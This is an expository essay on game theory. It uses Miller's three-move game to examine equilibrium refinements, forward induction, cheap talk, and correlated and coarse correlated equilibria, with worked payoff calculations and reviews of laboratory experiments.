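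Game theorists get from here to equilibrium by assuming that the players' beliefs are correct. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) cites a theorem by Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger that if two players both know the game, each other's rationality, and the probabilities each assigns to the other's moves, then those probabilities form a Nash equilibrium. The paper also lists ways players might come to share correct expectations. They may all have received the same advice from game theorists, have analysed identical information in the same way, or know how earlier players behaved.

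Rational players may not always be able to reach equilibrium by reasoning alone. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, proves that mutual knowledge of rationality and mutual knowledge of correct beliefs can contradict each other. The two are always consistent in two-player zero-sum games, but Miller's game is not zero-sum.

In *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) try to explain equilibrium play without assuming that players know each other to be rational. They impose two conditions on plausible moves. A player's plausible moves must all be best replies to a single belief, and they must stay plausible when the players discard the implausible ones. In almost all zero-sum games, the only moves that satisfy both conditions are the ones that players use in equilibrium.

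For Miller's game, the conditions give a weaker result. They exclude B and therefore the coin toss. But they allow A, C, X and Y to be plausible, since A and C are both best replies to an even chance of Y, and X and Y are both best replies to A. They also do not specify the probabilities, so they cannot by themselves rule out the profile with payoffs (4, 1/3).

This does not affect the argument from the three premises, because that argument assumes both players expect the same pair of strategies. It shows that they cannot jointly count on an improvement, but not that they will share any expectation at all.

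### Miller's objection

Iterated dominance, which discards dominated moves one after another, seems to settle which move to play without assuming that the players' beliefs are correct. It eliminates B first, then Y, then C, which leaves A.

The step that discards Y is weaker than the other two because X only weakly dominates Y, meaning that X beats Y against C but ties with it against A. Hillas and Kohlberg are wary of procedures that use weak dominance round after round, because each depends on an implicit assumption that moves discarded late are much more likely than moves discarded early. The only such refinement they consider well motivated allows weak dominance in the first round alone. In Miller's game, this refinement removes only B, because Y still beats X against B in that round.

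Miller disputes this assumption about likelihood. If the argument for A is correct, Player Two never gets to move. If Player Two does get to move, then by the argument Player One must have picked C, because a rational player never picks B. But the same argument implies that a rational player never picks C either. Ruling out C takes more steps than ruling out B, and Miller sees no reason why a longer proof should make C the likelier of two impossible events. Once Player One has done something the theory excludes, Player Two can no longer rely on the theory to rule out B.

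Player One also cannot dismiss C as irrational, because whether it is depends on what Player Two would do, and that depends on what Player Two would believe on getting to move. Miller concludes that the game has no solution, because finding one requires knowing how Player Two would respond to an event that is impossible under the only reasonable candidate solution.

One commenter replied that Miller's logic would also leave a prisoner's dilemma without a solution when the second player sees the first player's move. Standard reasoning has the first player defect, so the second never has to respond to cooperation, and the commenter suggested that Miller's logic would make that response undefined. But the second player in that game knows which move the first has made. If the first has cooperated, defecting gives the second a payoff of 5 rather than 3, whatever the first player's reason for cooperating.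 In Miller's game, Player Two has to guess which move Player One made, so Player One's reason matters.

Other game theorists had raised a similar objection to backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move to its first. Hillas and Kohlberg answer part of it with a game in which one player can stop at once for a payoff of 3 and can never get more than 2 by going on. A rational player won't make the mistake of going on, so we don't need to know what the other player would do after it. But they find this answer less convincing when a move is a mistake only because of how the other player would respond. Miller's game contains both kinds of mistake. B is a mistake whatever Player Two does, while C is a mistake only if Player Two is likely enough to pick X.

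### Slips and inferences

A common way to give Player Two something to believe is to suppose that players occasionally slip. Reinhard Selten introduced this idea, now known as the trembling hand, in 1975. An equilibrium passes his test if the players would still want to play it when there is a small chance of every mistake. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Halpern and Moses, 2016) characterises this kind of equilibrium, too, in terms of common knowledge of rationality, so assuming that players slip need not mean giving up the third premise.

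Another commenter applied this to Miller's game by requiring Player One to pick each move with at least some small probability *t*. Player One then picks B with probability *t* and no more, because A is always better.

- If Player Two picks Y more than half the time, Player One picks C as often as possible, and Player Two should switch to X.
- If Player Two picks Y less than half the time, Player One picks C only by mistake. B and C are then equally likely, and Player Two should switch to Y.

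So Player Two must pick Y half the time. Player Two is willing to do this only if C is twice as likely as B, so Player One picks C with probability 2*t*, and half of those picks are deliberate. The payoffs are 3 − *t* for Player One and 2*t* for Player Two, or 2.99 and 0.02 when *t* is 1%. As *t* approaches zero, the probability that Player One picks A approaches 1 and the payoffs approach (3, 0).

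The even mixture depends on assuming that all slips are equally likely. If Player One slips to C more than twice as often as to B, Player Two should pick X. Every equilibrium of Miller's game survives some pattern of slips, so the trembling-hand test rules none of them out.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium adds the restriction that players make worse mistakes far less often than milder ones. B gives Player One 2, and C gives 6 times the probability of Y. If that probability is below 1/3, C is the worse mistake, so a slip is almost certainly B and Player Two should pick Y. If it is above 1/3, a slip is almost certainly C and Player Two should pick X. The only consistent value is 1/3, with C twice as likely as B. A third commenter proposed this as the game's solution but withdrew it after deciding that the concept made no sense for this game. The calculation is correct, so the doubt must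 be about whether Player Two has any reason to treat an unexpected move as this kind of mistake.

The numbers are the same if Player One first decides whether to pick A and only then chooses between B and C. Without A, B is no longer dominated, and the remaining game has a single equilibrium, in which Player One picks C with probability 2/3 and Player Two picks Y with probability 1/3. This equilibrium is worth 2 to Player One, so Player One picks A at the start.

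In forward induction, Player Two assumes that the surprising move was deliberate and asks what a sensible person could have hoped to gain by passing up a sure 3. B could have given Player One at most 2, but C could have given 6. Player Two concludes that Player One was hoping for the 6, and picks X. This is a better reason to believe that Player One chose C than the length of a proof. A rational player who has misjudged Player Two might pick C, but no belief about Player Two would make B rational.

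| Account of the unexpected move | Player Two's belief | Chance of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Forward induction | C for certain | 0 |
| Proper equilibrium | C twice as likely as B | 1/3 |
| Equally likely slips | C twice as likely as B | 1/2 |

The two kinds of slip only determine what Player Two would believe off the path of play, meaning at a point the players never reach if all goes to plan. Both presuppose an equilibrium, and every equilibrium pays (3, 0). That payoff doesn't depend on an inference from an impossible event. If Player One could count on Y more than half the time, Player One would pick C, and Player Two would then get to move and would pick X. The payoffs are the same whether the chance of Y is 0, 1/3 or 1/2.

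Forward induction is a better defense of (3, 0), because it gives Player One a reason to expect X without assuming that Player One already knows Player Two's plan. But it requires Player Two to keep believing that Player One is rational after a surprising move. If Player Two instead gave up that belief and thought B and C equally likely, Player Two would pick Y, and a Player One who foresaw this would pick C. So Miller seems to be right that rationality and common knowledge of it do not settle what Player Two would do. This still doesn't justify the improvements, because although Player One might get 6 by correctly guessing what a confused opponent will do, the players cannot both plan on it.

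### Why stick to the odds?

The coin toss fails because Player One strictly prefers C to B. By contrast, a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent among the moves in the mixture. It is therefore unclear why a rational player in Matching Pennies should show each side exactly half the time, since any other mixture would give the same expected payoff.

McClennen and Gibbard both find this strange. Gibbard calls such cases neutral equilibria, because each player's strategy is a best response but not the only one. The equilibrium mixture is the only strategy a player can knowingly adopt and still consider best, because a player who knew they were going to show heads would expect the opponent to have foreseen it. But a player who adopts the mixture has no reason to prefer it to showing heads every time.

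McClennen took the strangeness as a sign that choosing against a rational opponent requires a different kind of reasoning from choosing against nature. Gibbard replies with a far-fetched example that has no opponent. In it, smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, which also makes them reckless about smoking. The higher the chance you give yourself of smoking, the likelier it is that you have the gene. At some intermediate chance, smoking and abstaining look equally good, and only that chance gives you no reason to change it once you have chosen it. Gibbard concludes that the puzzle arises whenever a choice is evidence about something it cannot affect, such as the other player's expectations in a game.

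Gibbard's tentative solution for games is to drop the assumption that rationality picks out a single strategy and allow that several choices may be equally rational. Suppose that Dick and Jane play a zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is mixed. Each may simply pick one move. The equilibrium requires only that each assign the right probabilities to the other's moves. The mixtures then describe each player's uncertainty about the other's move, so nobody has to explain why Jane should follow hers. Gibbard admits that he cannot develop this into a fully satisfactory theory.

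His solution removes the need for exact odds, but does not explain where Dick's probabilities come from. If any choice is equally rational for Jane, her rationality gives Dick no reason to choose one probability over another. John Harsanyi had suggested a source in 1973, which Hillas and Kohlberg describe. Suppose each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that only that player knows. Almost everyone then strictly prefers one of their moves, and the mixture describes how these preferences vary.

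Battle of the Sexes shows how this works. Give each player a small private bonus for going to their own favourite event, drawn evenly from between −*k* and *k*. If each goes to their favourite with probability *s*, the first player prefers ballet when the bonus exceeds 3*s* − 2. For this to happen with probability *s*, we need

*s* = (*k* + 2) / (2*k* + 3)

With *k* = 0.1 this is about 0.656, and as *k* shrinks it approaches 2/3, the probability in the mixed equilibrium. No player randomizes or has to keep to set probabilities.

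An indifferent player could, out of kindness, choose the reply that helps the other. Gibbard's view permits this, since it counts every best reply as equally rational. But the kindness leaves the player's own payoff unchanged only while the other player does not foresee it. If the first player in Battle of the Sexes is known to pick ballet half the time instead of two-thirds of the time, the second player will always pick boxing. The first player should then pick boxing too, which gives payoffs of (1, 2), better for both than the mixed equilibrium.

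Kindness does not lead to as good an outcome in Miller's game. When Player Two would pick Y exactly half the time, Player One can help Player Two by picking C without lowering Player One's own expected payoff. But a Player Two who expects this will pick X, and Player One will get 0. Player Two cannot help Player One without giving up some payoff. If Player One picks A, Player One gets 3 whatever Player Two does, and if Player One picks C, choosing Y instead of X lowers Player Two's payoff by 1.

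### Why a promise does not help

Miller's rules forbid communication, but allowing it would not be enough to secure the improvement. If the players could talk before the game and make any promises, but nobody enforced them, the game would still be non-cooperative in the sense used in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, where the players' choices are unenforceable. Legally binding contracts belong to cooperative game theory.

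Farrell and Rabin call an announcement self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out were the listener to believe it, and self-signaling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. "I'm going to the ballet" is both in Battle of the Sexes, while "I will cooperate" is neither in the prisoner's dilemma.

Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that even a promise to play an equilibrium may carry no information. Farrell and Rabin retell his example as a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope.

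| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis and Calliope would both like to hunt stag together, which is an equilibrium. If Artemis promises to hunt stag and thinks Calliope believes her, she will want to keep the promise. But if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because Artemis then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the same promise whatever she intended to do, so Calliope learns nothing from it. Hunting stag is Calliope's better choice only if the chance that Artemis does so exceeds 7/8.

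Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of this argument but suspect that talking would help the hunters a lot. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports an experiment that gives some support to both sides. Without communication, play in their coordination games converged on an equilibrium that was worse for both players, and non-binding talk moved it towards the better one. But the effect of talk depended on the payoffs and, as Aumann's argument suggests, agreements were fragile when players had a strict preference over the other's move.

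Promises in Miller's game are less credible than the hunters', because they fail both tests. Suppose Player One promises to toss a coin between B and C. If Player Two believes it and plans Y, Player One will want to pick C regardless of the coin. A Player One who intends to cheat also gains more from being believed, since cheating yields 6 and honesty yields 4. If Player Two promises to pick Y two times in three, and Player One believes it and picks C, Player Two will want to pick X. A Player Two who always meant to pick X would make the same promise, because Player Two gets 1 if it lures Player One away from A and loses nothing if it doesn't.

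Longer negotiations do not change this. Farrell and Rabin report a 1994 result by Rabin that if players talk for enough rounds before a game, then in every plausible equilibrium each can expect at least what they would get in the other's favourite Nash equilibrium of the original game. In Battle of the Sexes, this guarantees each player at least 1, up from 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium. In Miller's game, all the Nash equilibria give the same payoffs, so the result guarantees only 3 for Player One and 0 for Player Two.

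## Correlated equilibrium

Miller's players cannot help each other by making promises, because each would promise the same thing whatever they meant to do. A random signal avoids this problem because neither player controls it. In some games, players who act on the right kind of signal can both get more than in any Nash equilibrium, even though nobody forces them to.

*Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced correlated equilibrium. Suppose a referee draws a pair of moves from a joint randomisation that both players know, then privately tells each player only their own move. The players are free to disobey. If neither could ever gain by disobeying while the other obeys, the joint randomisation is a correlated equilibrium.

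The referee is only a convenience. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, explain that Aumann's original model has no referee, only events in the outside world, such as horse races or elections, about which the players may have different information. A referee who tells each player only their own move can reproduce any pattern of play that such events could support, because a player who wants to make a certain move after each of several observations also wants to make it when they know only that one of those observations occurred.

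### The obedience inequalities

Write *p*(*a*, *x*) for the probability that the referee draws *a* for the first player and *x* for the second, and *u*(*a*, *x*) for the first player's payoff. A first player who hears *a* thinks the second player has heard *x* with probability *p*(*a*, *x*)/*p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the total probability of hearing *a*. Obeying must pay at least as much on average as switching to some other move *b*. Multiplying both sides of that comparison by *p*(*a*) removes the division and leaves

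Σₓ *p*(*a*, *x*) [*u*(*a*, *x*) − *u*(*b*, *x*)] ≥ 0

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) shows that a joint randomisation is a correlated equilibrium exactly when it satisfies this inequality for every *a* and *b*, along with the matching inequalities for the second player.

The payoffs in these inequalities are known and the probabilities are unknown, so each inequality limits a weighted sum of the unknowns. Any expected payoff is also a weighted sum of the same unknowns. Finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest payoff is therefore a linear program, the problem of maximising one weighted sum while keeping others within limits, which computers can solve quickly even for large tables. Miller's game has six unknown probabilities and eight obedience inequalities. The same method can maximise either the players' combined payoff or Player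 One's payoff on the condition that Player Two gets at least some chosen amount, since that condition is also linear.

Nash equilibria are harder to find because the players must mix independently. Peeters and Potters (1999), in *On the Structure of the Set of Correlated Equilibria*, show that a correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if and only if

*p*(*a*, *x*) *p*(*b*, *y*) = *p*(*a*, *y*) *p*(*b*, *x*)

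for all moves *a* and *b* of the first player and *x* and *y* of the second. This condition multiplies unknowns together, so it is not linear. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the obedience inequalities, though, so every finite game has at least one correlated equilibrium.

Because the inequalities are linear, any weighted average of correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. The shared coin in Battle of the Sexes produces such an average. If it lands on ballet, each player knows that the other is going to the ballet and wants to go too. But a signal that both players see in full can only select among Nash equilibria, because the players must be playing one after each signal. All the Nash equilibria of Miller's game give payoffs of (3, 0), so a public signal can't improve on them. Players can go beyond averages of Nash equilibria only if at least one of them knows something that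 the other doesn't.

### Chicken

Private signals help in a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other.

| | Second player dares | Second player swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First player dares | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First player swerves | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one player dares and the other swerves. In the mixed equilibrium, each dares half the time, so they crash one time in four. Daring then yields half of 4, and swerving yields half of 1 plus half of 3, so each player averages 2 either way.

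A public coin that picks between the two pure equilibria prevents crashes and gives each player 5/2. A referee can do better by putting three tickets in a hat. The first ticket has the first player dare and the second swerve, the second ticket reverses these roles, and the third has both swerve. The referee draws a ticket and privately tells each player what to do.

A player who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "swerve", so obeying gives a payoff of 4 and disobeying gives 3. A player who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Swerving then gives an expected payoff of (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and daring gives (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so the player has no reason to disobey. Each player's expected payoff is (4 + 1 + 3)/3, or 8/3.

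This works because the players don't see the ticket. If they knew that both were about to swerve, each would dare instead, hoping for 4. Each swerves because the other may be about to dare.

The same temptation keeps the players from getting (3, 3). Let *s* be the probability that both swerve. When the first player hears "swerve", daring gains 1 if the second player swerves and loses 1 if the second player dares. The first player will therefore obey only if the ticket paying (1, 4) is at least as likely as the one paying (3, 3). Likewise, the second player will obey only if the ticket paying (4, 1) is at least as likely as the one paying (3, 3). So *s* can be at most 1/3. The players' payoffs total 6 when both swerve, 5 when only one does and 0 when they crash, so the average total is at most 5 + *s*, or 16/3. No correlated equilibrium can therefore give both players more than 8/3.

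The more the players fear a crash, the more often the referee can have both of them swerve. Aumann's 1987 paper uses payoffs of 6 each if both swerve, 7 for daring against a swerver, 2 for swerving against a darer, and 0 each for a crash. A player told to swerve would gain 1 by daring if the other swerves and lose 2 if the other dares, so the referee can make mutual swerving up to twice as likely as each of the other tickets. At that limit, mutual swerving has probability one half and each player averages 5.25, compared with 5 when the three tickets are equally likely and 4⅔ in the mixed equilibrium.

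### Why the referee cannot help Miller's players

In Miller's game, the referee achieves nothing at all. The proof applies the obedience inequalities one at a time.

1. A strictly dominates B, so Player One would never obey an instruction to play B. The referee can therefore never draw it.
2. When Player Two hears Y, obeying pays 2 if Player One has heard B, and switching to X pays 1 if Player One has heard C. Obedience requires 2*p*(B, Y) ≥ *p*(C, Y). Since B has probability zero, so does the pair of C and Y.
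3. The referee could then pair C only with X. But a Player One who hears C and knows that Player Two has heard X gets 0 by obeying and 3 by picking A. The referee can therefore never draw C either.

Only A remains, with payoffs of (3, 0). The only other condition is that X be at least as likely as Y, since otherwise Player One would prefer C to A. So the correlated equilibria of Miller's game are exactly its Nash equilibria.

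In some games with several stages, an argument like this no longer applies if the players receive the signal later. Forges and Ray give an example due to Roger Myerson. The first player can stay out, which pays both players 3, or enter a version of Battle of the Sexes in which the two good results pay (2, 7) and (7, 2). Entering and then going for (2, 7) can never pay the first player more than 2, so staying out strictly dominates that plan. If the signal arrives before the game, the first player will therefore never follow the plan, and the second player can never expect more than 3. But if both players see a coin toss after the first player has entered, they can use it to choose between the two good results, and each can expect 4.5. The first player enters because 4.5 is more than 3, and can no longer stay out if the toss selects (2, 7).

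Miller's game looks similar, since Player One has an outside option, A, worth 3 and a dominated move that would help Player Two. Suppose Player One first decides whether to pick A. If Player One doesn't, the players receive a signal before Player One chooses between B and C. Without A, the only Nash equilibrium is mixed and worth 2 to Player One. Peeters and Potters prove that if a game with two moves per player has only one Nash equilibrium, and that equilibrium is completely mixed, the game has no other correlated equilibrium. So a signal sent after Player One rejects A can't make the remaining game worth more than 2 to Player One, who would rather pick A and get 3.

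Aumann's 1987 theorem makes this result matter even without a referee. Suppose the players start with the same probabilities for everything they are uncertain about, including each other's choices, and then learn different things. If each always maximises expected payoff given what they know, their moves follow a correlated equilibrium. The players need not randomise or know each other's strategies. The equilibrium's probabilities describe how an outside observer would expect them to move.

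In Miller's game, the theorem implies that Player One picks A. Common knowledge of rationality alone does not imply this, because it allows Player One to pick C expecting Y while Player Two plans Y expecting A. Those beliefs cannot come from shared starting probabilities. If C and Y had any chance of occurring together, a Player Two who got to move would realise that Player One had probably picked C, and would pick X. This argument avoids Miller's objection because it does not depend on what Player Two should believe after an event of probability zero. Its weak point is the assumption of shared starting probabilities. Aumann defends this assumption by attributing differences of opinion to differences in information and experience, but two strangers who meet once may start with different expectations.

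### Accepting the device in advance

The referee can sustain more joint randomisations if the players have to decide whether to obey before they hear their instructions. Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed this arrangement in 1978. Each player either agrees to make whatever move the referee draws for them or refuses and chooses a move alone. A joint randomisation is a coarse correlated equilibrium if each player would rather agree than play any fixed move, given that the other agrees. In *Correlated optimin*, Seven (2026) distinguishes this from correlated equilibrium by the timing of deviations.

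The condition for the first player is

Σ *p*(*a*, *x*) *u*(*a*, *x*) ≥ Σ *p*(*a*, *x*) *u*(*b*, *x*) for every fixed move *b*

where both sums run over all pairs of moves. Adding up the obedience inequalities for every instruction the first player might hear gives this condition, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one. The two concepts coincide if every player has only two moves. Refusing in order to play *b* every time then changes what the player does after only one instruction, so it is the same as disobeying that instruction.

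Player One has three moves, so in Miller's game the two concepts can differ. Let the referee draw from these pairs:

| Referee's draw | Probability | Payoffs | Player One's payoff from always playing C instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and X | 4/13 | 3, 0 | 0 |
| B and Y | 3/13 | 2, 2 | 6 |
| C and Y | 6/13 | 6, 0 | 6 |

Player One expects (12 + 6 + 36)/13, or 54/13, from agreeing. Refusing and always playing C gives 0 with probability 4/13 and 6 otherwise, which also averages 54/13. The other fixed moves give 3 and 2. Player Two expects 6/13 whether agreeing, always playing X or always playing Y. Neither can gain by refusing, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Both players prefer its payoffs, about 4.15 and 0.46, to (3, 0).

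The draw of A and X only gives the players their equilibrium payoffs, but it deters Player One from refusing. If Player One always plays C, they gain 4 whenever the referee draws B and lose 3 whenever the referee draws A. These gains and losses cancel at the probabilities in the table. Under the fair coin toss between B and C, Player Two would always play Y, so Player One could refuse, always play C and get 6 instead of 4.

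The players' payoffs still fall short of the frontier, where Player Two gets 12/13 when Player One gets 54/13. That is twice what Player Two gets with this device. No device that both players would accept can do better, as one can check by comparing three numbers for each pair of moves.

| | AX | AY | BX | BY | CX | CY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player One's gain from agreeing instead of always playing C | 3 | −3 | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
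| Player One's payoff plus four times Player Two's | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum of the two rows | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Player One agrees only if the first row averages at least zero. The last row never exceeds 6, so its average can't either, and the middle row therefore averages at most 6. Player Two then gets at most a quarter of the difference between 6 and Player One's payoff, compared with half on the frontier. The device above reaches this limit and is the best acceptable one for Player One. The best acceptable device for Player Two draws A and X with probability 1/2, B and Y with probability 3/8, and C and Y with probability 1/8, for payoffs of (3, 3/4).

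In Player One's favourite device, B is the only instruction that requires a binding agreement. A Player One who hears A or C is already making the best reply to Player Two's instruction. A Player Two who hears Y thinks C is twice as likely as B, and so expects 2/3 from either move. But a Player One who hears B knows that Player Two will play Y, and would rather get 6 from C than 2 from B. This temptation is also why the referee has to draw A at all, since the only benefit of refusing is playing C in place of B. If Player One could be relied on to play B when told to, the referee could use the fair coin toss and Player Two would willingly play Y.

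Miller's game is not unusual in gaining only from advance acceptance. Moulin and Vial's own example, as Forges and Ray present it, is a game in which dominance settles everything:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Centre | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Top strictly dominates Bottom. Once Bottom is gone, Left beats both other columns, and then Top beats Centre, so the only correlated equilibrium pays (3, 3). If the referee instead draws each of the three diagonal cells with equal probability, each player expects 4 from agreeing and at most 8/3 from refusing. Forges and Ray report a similar result for a class of economic games that includes duopolies and public goods provision. In these games, private instructions that players may disobey achieve nothing beyond Nash equilibrium, while coarse correlated equilibria bring substantial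 improvements.

### When correlation helps

In a two-player zero-sum game, signals don't help the players, because every correlated equilibrium gives them the same payoffs as the Nash equilibria do. Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, extend this to games in which, roughly, each player ranks their own moves as they would in some zero-sum game, even if the payoffs don't sum to zero. They prove that these are exactly the games in which no scheme from a broad family of correlation schemes, including Aumann's, can improve on any completely mixed equilibrium, meaning one where both players use all their moves.

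In Matching Pennies with a bonus for the second player, both players would prefer (1/4, 3/4) to the equilibrium. But the bonus leaves their incentives unchanged, so the only correlated equilibrium is still the one in which both show each side half the time. A signal therefore cannot always secure a joint plan that both players prefer. Moulin and Vial's theorem does not cover Miller's game, which has no completely mixed equilibrium.

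Peeters and Potters show that, in two-player games with two moves each, private signals allow more than averaging Nash equilibria only when the game has three separate equilibria, two pure and one mixed, as Chicken and Battle of the Sexes do. When payoffs are drawn independently at random, a game has a one-in-eight chance of having three such equilibria.

Deleting one of the two cells that are not pure equilibria from the mixed equilibrium, and scaling up the probabilities of the other three to sum to 1, gives a new correlated equilibrium. In the version of Chicken that pays (3, 3) for mutual swerving, each cell starts at 1/4. Deleting the crash gives the referee's three equally likely tickets. Deleting mutual swerving gives another correlated equilibrium, but it pays each player only 5/3, less than the mixed equilibrium does.

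The new equilibria also don't always improve on a public coin. In Battle of the Sexes, if we delete the cell where each player goes alone to their own favourite event, the couple meet four times in five and get 6/5 each. That is more than the 2/3 from the mixed equilibrium but less than the 3/2 from a shared coin. Private signals help more in Chicken because the cell where both players swerve has the highest total payoff but isn't an equilibrium.

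Larger groups of players have many more ways to correlate their moves. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) shows that, generically, every Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomise has a correlated equilibrium that improves on it. The set of correlated equilibria forms a solid with flat faces. An aim such as the highest total payoff is almost always best met at a single corner of this solid, so an equilibrium that is not at a corner can be improved on, whatever the aim.

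An equilibrium in which three players mix independently cannot be a corner, because it gives positive probability to too many combinations of moves. If *n* players have two moves each, there are 2*n* obedience inequalities, so a corner can give positive probability to at most 2*n* + 1 combinations. When all *n* players mix independently, all 2ⁿ combinations have positive probability. With three players, that is eight combinations, one more than a corner allows. Rudov and colleagues extend the result to players who mix over different numbers of moves.

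The improvement might still harm some players. In a generic game with *n* players, a correlated equilibrium can provably make everyone strictly better off if at least 8 + log₂ *n* players randomise. Among a thousand players, 18 are enough. No game with fewer than twelve players can meet this condition, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so smaller games may also have improvements that benefit everyone.

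Two-player games have no such general rule, because generically all their Nash equilibria are corners of the set of correlated equilibria. In Chicken, the mixed equilibrium is the correlated equilibrium in which the players' moves match most often, but both players prefer the three tickets. Whether signals can help two players therefore depends on their payoffs. Dubey's result that mixed equilibria are generically inefficient doesn't settle this, because Dubey compared them with every joint randomisation, including those whose instructions players would disobey.

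Rudov and colleagues also consider a very large population in which each person chooses whether to join an activity, such as a protest, that is worthwhile only if neither too few nor too many take part. If a fraction *θ* joins, each participant gets 8*θ*(1 − *θ*) − 1, which is positive when *θ* is between about 0.15 and 0.85, and everyone else gets 0. As the population grows, everyone's payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches 0, because whenever participation is worthwhile, more people join until it no longer is.

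In the best correlated equilibrium, a referee tells everyone to stay out about 23% of the time, and otherwise tells a random 65% of people to join. Someone who hears "join" knows that 65% are joining, and so wants to join. Someone who hears "stay out" thinks there is about a 45% chance that nobody is joining, in which case they would lose 1 by joining. That possible loss exactly offsets the possible gain from joining a successful protest. Each person gets about 0.41 on average, compared with about 0.55 if the referee could order the best number to join. As in Chicken, people obey the less attractive instruction because they don't know what the others have heard.

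### How much it is worth

Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008), in *On the Value of Correlation*, measure the gain with two ratios for games without negative payoffs. The mediation value is the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium divided by the highest in any Nash equilibrium. The enforcement value is the highest total payoff of any outcome in the game divided by the highest in any correlated equilibrium, so it measures how much more the players could get in total if someone could compel them to follow a chosen strategy.

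In the Chicken game with payoffs of (3, 3) for mutual swerving, the highest total payoff is 5 in a Nash equilibrium, 16/3 in a correlated equilibrium and 6 overall. The mediation value is therefore 16/15 and the enforcement value is 9/8. With private signals, the players can get a third of the possible gain over the best Nash equilibrium total. The signals may be worth more to them than that suggests, because each of the best Nash equilibria gives one player 4 and the other 1, and the players may be unable to agree on who gets the 4.

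The gain can be larger if swerving alone is worth almost nothing. Suppose a player who dares against a swerver gets 1 and the swerver gets 0.01, while both get 0.99 if they both swerve and 0 if they crash. In the best Nash equilibrium, the players' payoffs total 1.01. With three equally likely tickets, one for each outcome other than a crash, their expected total is 4/3, about 32% more.

In symmetric versions of Chicken without negative payoffs, the gain is at most a third. Let *d* be the probability that each player dares in the mixed equilibrium. Deleting the crash, which has probability *d*², multiplies the total payoff by at most 1/(1 − *d*²). If *d* is at most 1/2, this factor is at most 4/3. If *d* is greater than 1/2, both players swerve in less than a third of the draws that remain after the crash is deleted. Their total payoff in those draws is at most twice that of a pure equilibrium,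 and in the other draws they play a pure equilibrium, so the gain is less than a third.

Both ratios depend on adding the players' payoffs. In Miller's game, the mediation value is 1 in any units because correlated and Nash equilibria give the same payoffs. The enforcement value is 2 in the original table, but multiplying Player Two's payoffs by 100 raises it to about 67. The enforcement value therefore shows that compulsion could achieve something that signals can't, but its size doesn't measure how much.

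### Do people follow the advice?

Forges and Ray review laboratory experiments in which people play games like Chicken after receiving private recommendations. They conclude from two of these experiments (Cason and Sharma, 2007; Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) that people follow recommendations from a correlated equilibrium and learn to ignore those that don't come from one.

Duffy and Feltovich's participants followed about 75% of "good" recommendations in Chicken and 53% of "bad" ones. A coin toss would match the advice half the time, so the bad advice seems to have had almost no influence, and the good advice about half of its possible influence. Forges and Ray describe the bad advice as coming from devices that are not correlated equilibria, but the title of the original paper, *Correlated equilibria good and bad*, suggests that it came from a correlated equilibrium with poor payoffs. If so,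 people responded to how much the advice was worth to them as well as to whether they could gain by disobeying.

We can check whether such advice would raise payoffs using a later experiment by Bone and colleagues (2024). In their version of Chicken, a crash pays 2 each, mutual swerving pays 14 each, and a lone darer gets 17 while the swerver gets 11. The mixed equilibrium, in which each player dares a quarter of the time, pays an average of 13.25. The three-ticket device pays an average of 14 if everyone obeys, and so does a public coin, because the two players' payoffs total 28 in every outcome except the crash. With the device, a player gains 3 on average by obeying either instruction, as long as the other player obeys. Yet participants followed only 75% of private recommendations to swerve and 65% of those to dare.

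Doubts about whether the other player would obey could explain this difference. A player who hears "dare" knows that the other has heard "swerve". If the other swerves only 75% of the time, daring yields an expected 0.75 × 17 + 0.25 × 2 = 13.25, and swerving yields the same, 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 11 = 13.25. So at the rate of obedience in the experiment, players could expect to gain by obeying "swerve" but not by obeying "dare".

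Advice that would improve on Nash equilibrium if players always obeyed it may also fail to do so when they ignore a quarter or a third of their instructions. If each player independently disobeyed at these rates, they would crash about 13% of the time and average about 12.45 each. In the mixed equilibrium, they crash about 6% of the time and average 13.25. This doesn't show that the advice hurt the participants, since people without advice may not play the equilibrium either.

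In Battle of the Sexes, Duffy, Lai and Lim (2017) found that more people coordinated when recommendations named the moves than when they used a code. Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) found that people were less likely to follow recommendations as the payoffs became more unequal. Friedman and colleagues (2022) tested whether participants' joint play would fit a correlated equilibrium without an outside device, as some theories of learning predict. Rudov and colleagues cite this experiment among the evidence that correlated equilibrium is relevant to real behaviour.

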